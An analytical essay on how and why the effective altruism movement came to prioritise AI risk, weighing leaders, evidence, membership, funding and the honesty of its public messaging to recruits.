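| 2012 | William MacAskill | Wrote approvingly that new members often start with poverty or animals and then find the case for reducing existential risk convincing |

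In a 2011 conversation on Felicifia, a high-school student noted that 80,000 Hours, then called High Impact Careers, always talked about lives saved. A leader of Giving What We Can, who wrote as "utilitymonster", replied that this was exactly right. The leader said the group should talk about lives saved in public and let its most committed members hear about existential risk, and could direct resources to reducing that risk if an excellent opportunity came up later. utilitymonster also guessed that 10 to 15 percent of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were already very interested in existential risk.

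This seems clearly to be advice to keep up a public face. But the plan depended on finding an excellent opportunity, and Utilitymonster was still waiting for one in 2011, so the decision to put large sums into AI had not yet been made.

Gleiberman also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it might bring more people into "the actual plot". However, Yudkowsky ran none of the movement's main organisations, and many people in them disagreed with him.

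Gleiberman's account fits Oxford much better than it fits GiveWell. Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012, which would be strange if he secretly supported it. In January 2013 he told GiveWell's board that he had never believed proven programmes were the only way to do the most good, and Gleiberman treats this as rewriting history. But he had set up GiveWell Labs in 2011 to look beyond such programmes, and it recommended no grants for AI in 2013. His loss of interest in randomised trials therefore doesn't show that he was already convinced about superintelligence.

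Many of the early texts are also about existential risk in general. Shulman had settled on AI by 2007, but in January 2014 80,000 Hours staff still listed AI alongside asteroids and pandemics.

One member replied to Gleiberman that the ambiguity is in the idea of effective altruism itself. Someone who wants to do the most good may end up buying mosquito nets or working on AI, depending on whether they think people can influence the distant future. This is true, but it doesn't explain the 2011 conversation, in which a leader gave advice about publicity.

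Many of the movement's defenders accept Gleiberman's dates. They deny that there was a sudden turn to the far future, and cite its prominence at the 2013 summit and for some years before as proof that little has changed. Gleiberman takes the same early interest as a sign of concealment. Both sides can cite public documents, since the forums were open to anyone, but someone who had read about effective altruism in a newspaper had no reason to look for a utilitarian message board.

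Gleiberman's thesis is harder to test when she applies it to the present. She argues that the movement keeps supporting poverty charities partly to protect its reputation, and she has some good quotations. Jonas Vollmer, for example, said in 2018 that his fundraising group prioritized the long-term future but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities, though this is evidence only about his group. If donations to AI research and donations to malaria charities both support the thesis, no pattern of giving could count against it. Gleiberman does say that she doesn't doubt the members' sincerity. She claims that they disguised their priorities, not that they wanted to do harm.

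### Leaders first, members later

A participant who had watched from far outside Oxford and California later recalled that the shift came from the leaders. A minority from LessWrong had always thought AI was supremely important, but this view seemed much more common at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Around 2014, people gossiped on Facebook that some of the centre's staff saw poverty as a way to draw newcomers towards AI. From about 2015, in this account, the people worried about AI won over other leaders, including Karnofsky, one at a time.

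The participant admitted paying less attention by then, and gossip remembered years later is weak evidence. But dated records show roughly the same order of events. 80,000 Hours published its career guide for AI safety in 2015, when about one member in six wanted the cause to receive no resources. It ranked AI first in 2016, and by the 2017 survey most of the outright opposition had disappeared.

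People who adopted a view later than others weren't necessarily deferring to them. Some members did defer. In a 2020 comment that Gleiberman quotes, one described feeling "a vague obligation to join in" because all the smart people they trusted seemed to care about the far future, though the same member also thought the case was well argued. Another wrote in 2013, before any of the movement's main organisations had put AI first, that talking to effective altruists had changed his priorities from poverty to animals and the far future.

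Karnofsky, GiveWell's leader, also took up AI later than many of the movement's members. In the 2014 survey, two in five respondents ticked AI as a cause they supported, while he was still investigating whether to fund it. The leaders who took it up early were mostly in Oxford.

One member of the movement wanted to rerun history from 2008 with Ord, MacAskill and Bostrom working in different countries, to see whether effective altruism would still have taken up AI. Peter Singer is the closest available comparison. He inspired much of the movement and shared its utilitarian outlook, but he didn't work near Bostrom. In his 2015 book on effective altruism, according to Gleiberman, he treated AI as one of the stranger topics that philosophically minded members liked to discuss, and since 2019 he has been increasingly alarmed by the movement's focus on the far future. This suggests that the leaders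 were influenced by the people they worked with. But Singer is decades older than the Oxford founders and had spent most of his career on poverty and animals, so he had other reasons to resist the change.

*EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0* blames a different group, Leverage Research, which ran the first summits. The post alleges that Leverage gained full control of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018, which other members strongly disputed. Even if the allegation were true, it would explain the change poorly, because by 2018 AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list for two years and Open Philanthropy had already recommended its grant to OpenAI.

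### The evidence about AI

The account most flattering to effective altruists is that they are unusually good at judging ideas, so they gradually settled on the best one. People who work on AI risk tend to give a more specific version. They say the movement learned that AI as capable as people might be only a couple of decades away, and that hardly anyone in the field had checked how hard it would be to make such a system safe.

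Karnofsky's change of mind is the best evidence for this account. It was public and embarrassing, and the events that prompted it, such as progress in deep learning, were mostly ones anyone could observe. Members who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys also changed their minds while AI was visibly improving. In March 2016, for example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, about a decade sooner than many experts had expected.

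None of this can explain why Ord or Shulman started to worry, because they did so long before it happened. A comment that seems to date from 2012, which a reader quoted under Frank's post, shows how someone could reach the same conclusion without any news about AI. The writer, who was apparently speaking for 80,000 Hours, argued that saving a life in a poor country does most of its good by slightly speeding up technological progress. The figures were only illustrative:

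| Effect of saving one life | Value |
|---|---|
| Benefit to the person saved | N |
| Harm to farm animals, as that person eats meat and the country develops | −10N |
| Benefit of faster progress | 1,000N |

The writer added that reducing existential risk was worth far more than even this. In a survey of 80,000 Hours members, 34 percent had said they planned to donate to existential risk causes. The calculation does not depend on how capable AI was in 2012.

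These early members may well have followed an argument, but it was Bostrom's argument about the size of the future. The evidence about AI came later and persuaded people, including Karnofsky, who had not found Bostrom's argument convincing.

### The kind of people who joined

Matthews attributed the interest in AI to the movement's male, technical membership. Survey differences between men and women, and between the Bay Area and elsewhere, give this explanation some support.

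The movement's mostly male and technical membership doesn't fully explain the change, because the membership was already like that when poverty was its clear favourite cause. Many of the 184 people who answered both surveys moved AI up their lists, though their sex and upbringing had not changed in the eighteen months between. Their backgrounds may have made them easy to persuade, but something else must have persuaded them. The explanation also fits Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead poorly, since they were philosophers.

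A movement's membership can also change as people leave. The philosopher Michael Plant (2017), in *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, warned that people who disliked the prevailing view would leave silently, and that those who stayed would grow more confident because everyone around them agreed. He said in the comments that he knew several people who had not come back because they found the far-future ideas too weird. Nobody seems to have counted such people, and the surveys couldn't reach most of them.

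The Centre for Effective Altruism also became more selective about recruits. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked there on building the movement, argued for spreading its ideas to fewer people in more depth, because the mass media reduced them to slogans about giving money to GiveWell's charities. By 2018 the centre described its outreach as a funnel and concentrated on the people near the bottom, who might work full-time on its priorities. Gleiberman thinks this favoured people already disposed to care about risk from AI. If she is right, this selectivity would have raised support for the cause in later surveys, but it came too late to explain much of the change between 2015 and 2017.

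Prestige may also have contributed to the change. Gregory Lewis, who had criticized the 2014 survey, wrote in 2016 that people focused on the far future were, with many exceptions, "generally better informed and cleverer" than those who worked on poverty. The movement greatly admired cleverness, so young members would likely have noticed which cause was associated with it.

### Money and jobs

In April 2017, a month after the grant to OpenAI, Ben Hoffman published an essay called "Effective altruism is self-recommending". It opens with a three-year-old whose parents have given her a chart to fill with stickers she earns for good behaviour. One morning she covers the whole chart in stickers and expects them to be proud of her. Hoffman thought the movement's organisations had similarly begun to present the money they moved and the people they recruited as achievements, and to use these totals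 to ask for more money and trust before anyone could tell whether the work had helped. He compared this to a Ponzi scheme, which keeps going as long as new investors are impressed by how many others have already joined.

Hoffman's comparison is unkind, but the problem behind it is real. GiveWell had earned donors' trust with charities whose results it could check. People from the same circle then asked for trust on AI, where nobody would be able to check the results for decades. EA Funds had just begun to ask small donors for this kind of trust.

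Plant described how jobs could have a similar effect. Many people wanted to work at effective altruist organisations and to be liked by influential members. If they thought certain opinions would help, they would probably drift towards those opinions without being dishonest.

The timing limits how far funding can explain the change. The Oxford leaders were interested in existential risk years before Good Ventures funded any AI work, and 80,000 Hours published its full profile of AI risk in April 2016, a month before Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority. Open Philanthropy's AI grants before March 2017, including the one to the Future of Life Institute, totaled less than $8 million. The 2017 survey opened only weeks after the OpenAI grant, so very few of the members who had become more favorable to AI work by then can have held jobs funded by these grants.

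Funding could still have influenced members through Karnofsky's reputation, since those who trusted him on malaria might also have trusted him on AI. But this would not explain why he funded work on AI.

The funding account is much more plausible for the period after 2017. Open Philanthropy was then paying for both research posts and career advice, so people who wanted a career in effective altruism had a good practical reason to take an interest in AI.

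### Which accounts the dates can separate

The table takes each pair of explanations and asks whether the order of events favours one over the other.

| Accounts | Do the dates separate them? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original aim and leaders | Partly | Both fit Oxford before 2014, but Karnofsky opposed the cause in 2012 and came round later |
| Original aim and evidence | Yes | Ord and Shulman worried years before the evidence that moved Karnofsky |
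| Original aim and membership | No | A founding group from utilitarian and LessWrong circles fits both |
| Original aim and money | Yes | The founders' interest came first, by up to a decade |
| Leaders and evidence | No | Leaders who spent their days reading about AI would change first on either account |
| Leaders and membership | No | Leaders and members had similar backgrounds, and many LessWrong readers worried early |
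| Leaders and money | Until about 2015 | After that, Karnofsky was both a leading convert and the person directing the most money |
| Evidence and membership | Partly | The 184 people changed their opinions but not their backgrounds, which may still have made them receptive |
| Evidence and money | For leaders, mostly; for members, no | The leaders' interest came before the large grants, but members changed while evidence and grants were both arriving |
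| Membership and money | Until about 2016 | The membership was already technical before the grants, but the new jobs then favoured technical people |

The two explanations that are hardest to separate are the influence of leaders and the influence of evidence. To separate them, the survey team would have had to ask members in 2015 and 2017 what they had read, whom they trusted and what had changed their minds.

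### What newcomers heard

People who agree on when the leaders changed their minds can still disagree about whether those leaders were honest with recruits. In July 2017 Plant complained that effective altruism marketed itself mostly with poverty, while many of its active members thought other causes were more important. He thought the movement might have grown out of Singer's writing on poverty and been slow to update its publicity, or its organisers might have thought poverty was easier to sell than AI. Either way, he thought a recruit who found out later would stop trusting the person who had recruited them.

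Plant wanted the organisations to be open about their priorities. He also wanted those that spoke to the general public to explain which problems mattered most under several moral views, without endorsing any one of them. He called this moral inclusivity.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that it was "a big problem" when people presented effective altruism as being about poverty while supporting other causes. He said that 80,000 Hours had stopped doing so in January 2014, when it published its ranking of causes, and that it offered a quiz for readers who didn't share its values. Plant added a correction to his post but still thought that an organisation wasn't being inclusive if it had a preferred answer and attached a quiz. Todd's defence is sound for the years after 2014, but by saying that 80,000 Hours had stopped, he conceded that it had previously presented effective altruism this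 way, which utilitymonster had recommended in 2011.

Giving What We Can said that it was rewriting its website to reflect its openness to different causes, but that its articles would still reflect the interests of its members, most of whom cared mainly about global health. Another commenter pointed out that poverty had come first in every survey of the movement, so publicity about poverty might represent the members quite accurately. Plant noticed that these answers didn't fit together well, since Giving What We Can was following its members while 80,000 Hours was following its staff.

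Todd also argued that AI would rank highly even for people who placed no value on future generations. He supposed a 10 percent chance of advanced AI within the lifetimes of people now alive and, if it came, a 10 percent chance of disaster. With 7.5 billion people at risk, that makes 75 million expected deaths, or one to two million a year. AI's score for scale would fall from 15 to 12, a drop of about thirtyfold on 80,000 Hours' scoring system, but AI would stay near the top of the list. 80,000 Hours could have given more prominence to this argument, which required newcomers to accept much less philosophy.

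Todd added that more than 90 percent of the people at his workshops valued future generations. Plant suspected that this figure came from asking whether they would rather prevent the suffering of one person next year or of a hundred people a century from now. If so, the figure doesn't show much, since people who see no value in creating happy lives could give the same answer.

One commenter saw no need to close the gap and wrote that outreach should use whatever attracted the masses. Plant asked how the commenter would feel on learning that Plant considered them one of the masses and was trying to manipulate them.

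The argument over candour was already under way in January 2017, when the blogger srconstantin, in *EA has a lying problem*, quoted Todd's response to a forum essay criticising the Giving What We Can pledge. Todd wrote that discussing such topics in public took a long time and could easily "make the organisation look bad", while the benefits might be slight. His comment was about how busy staff should spend their time, not about AI. But donors have less reason to trust an organisation's reasoning if it weighs public criticism mainly by its effect on growth. Salon (2022) went further and told readers to be very cautious about anything MacAskill and his colleagues said in public, because the movement put so much effort into managing its brand.

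Recruits remembered the experience differently. Gleiberman quotes one who joined because of the charities GiveWell recommended, took several years to accept the case for focusing on the far future, and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to find that the core members cared most about the far future, because he thought their reasoning was sound. But he was uneasy that he had learned so little about this priority from the public material, and said the arrangement resembled "a conspiracy or a church", though he acknowledged that this was somewhat exaggerated.

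MacAskill is the hardest case for the movement's defenders. When he promoted his book on the long-term future in 2022, he said he hadn't always accepted these ideas and gave *Doing Good Better* as an example of his earlier work on poverty. He said the arguments had eventually won him over. Most readers would conclude that this happened after *Doing Good Better* came out in 2015. He may have taken years to be fully convinced, as many people do, but he had been recommending the arguments to other effective altruists since at least 2012.
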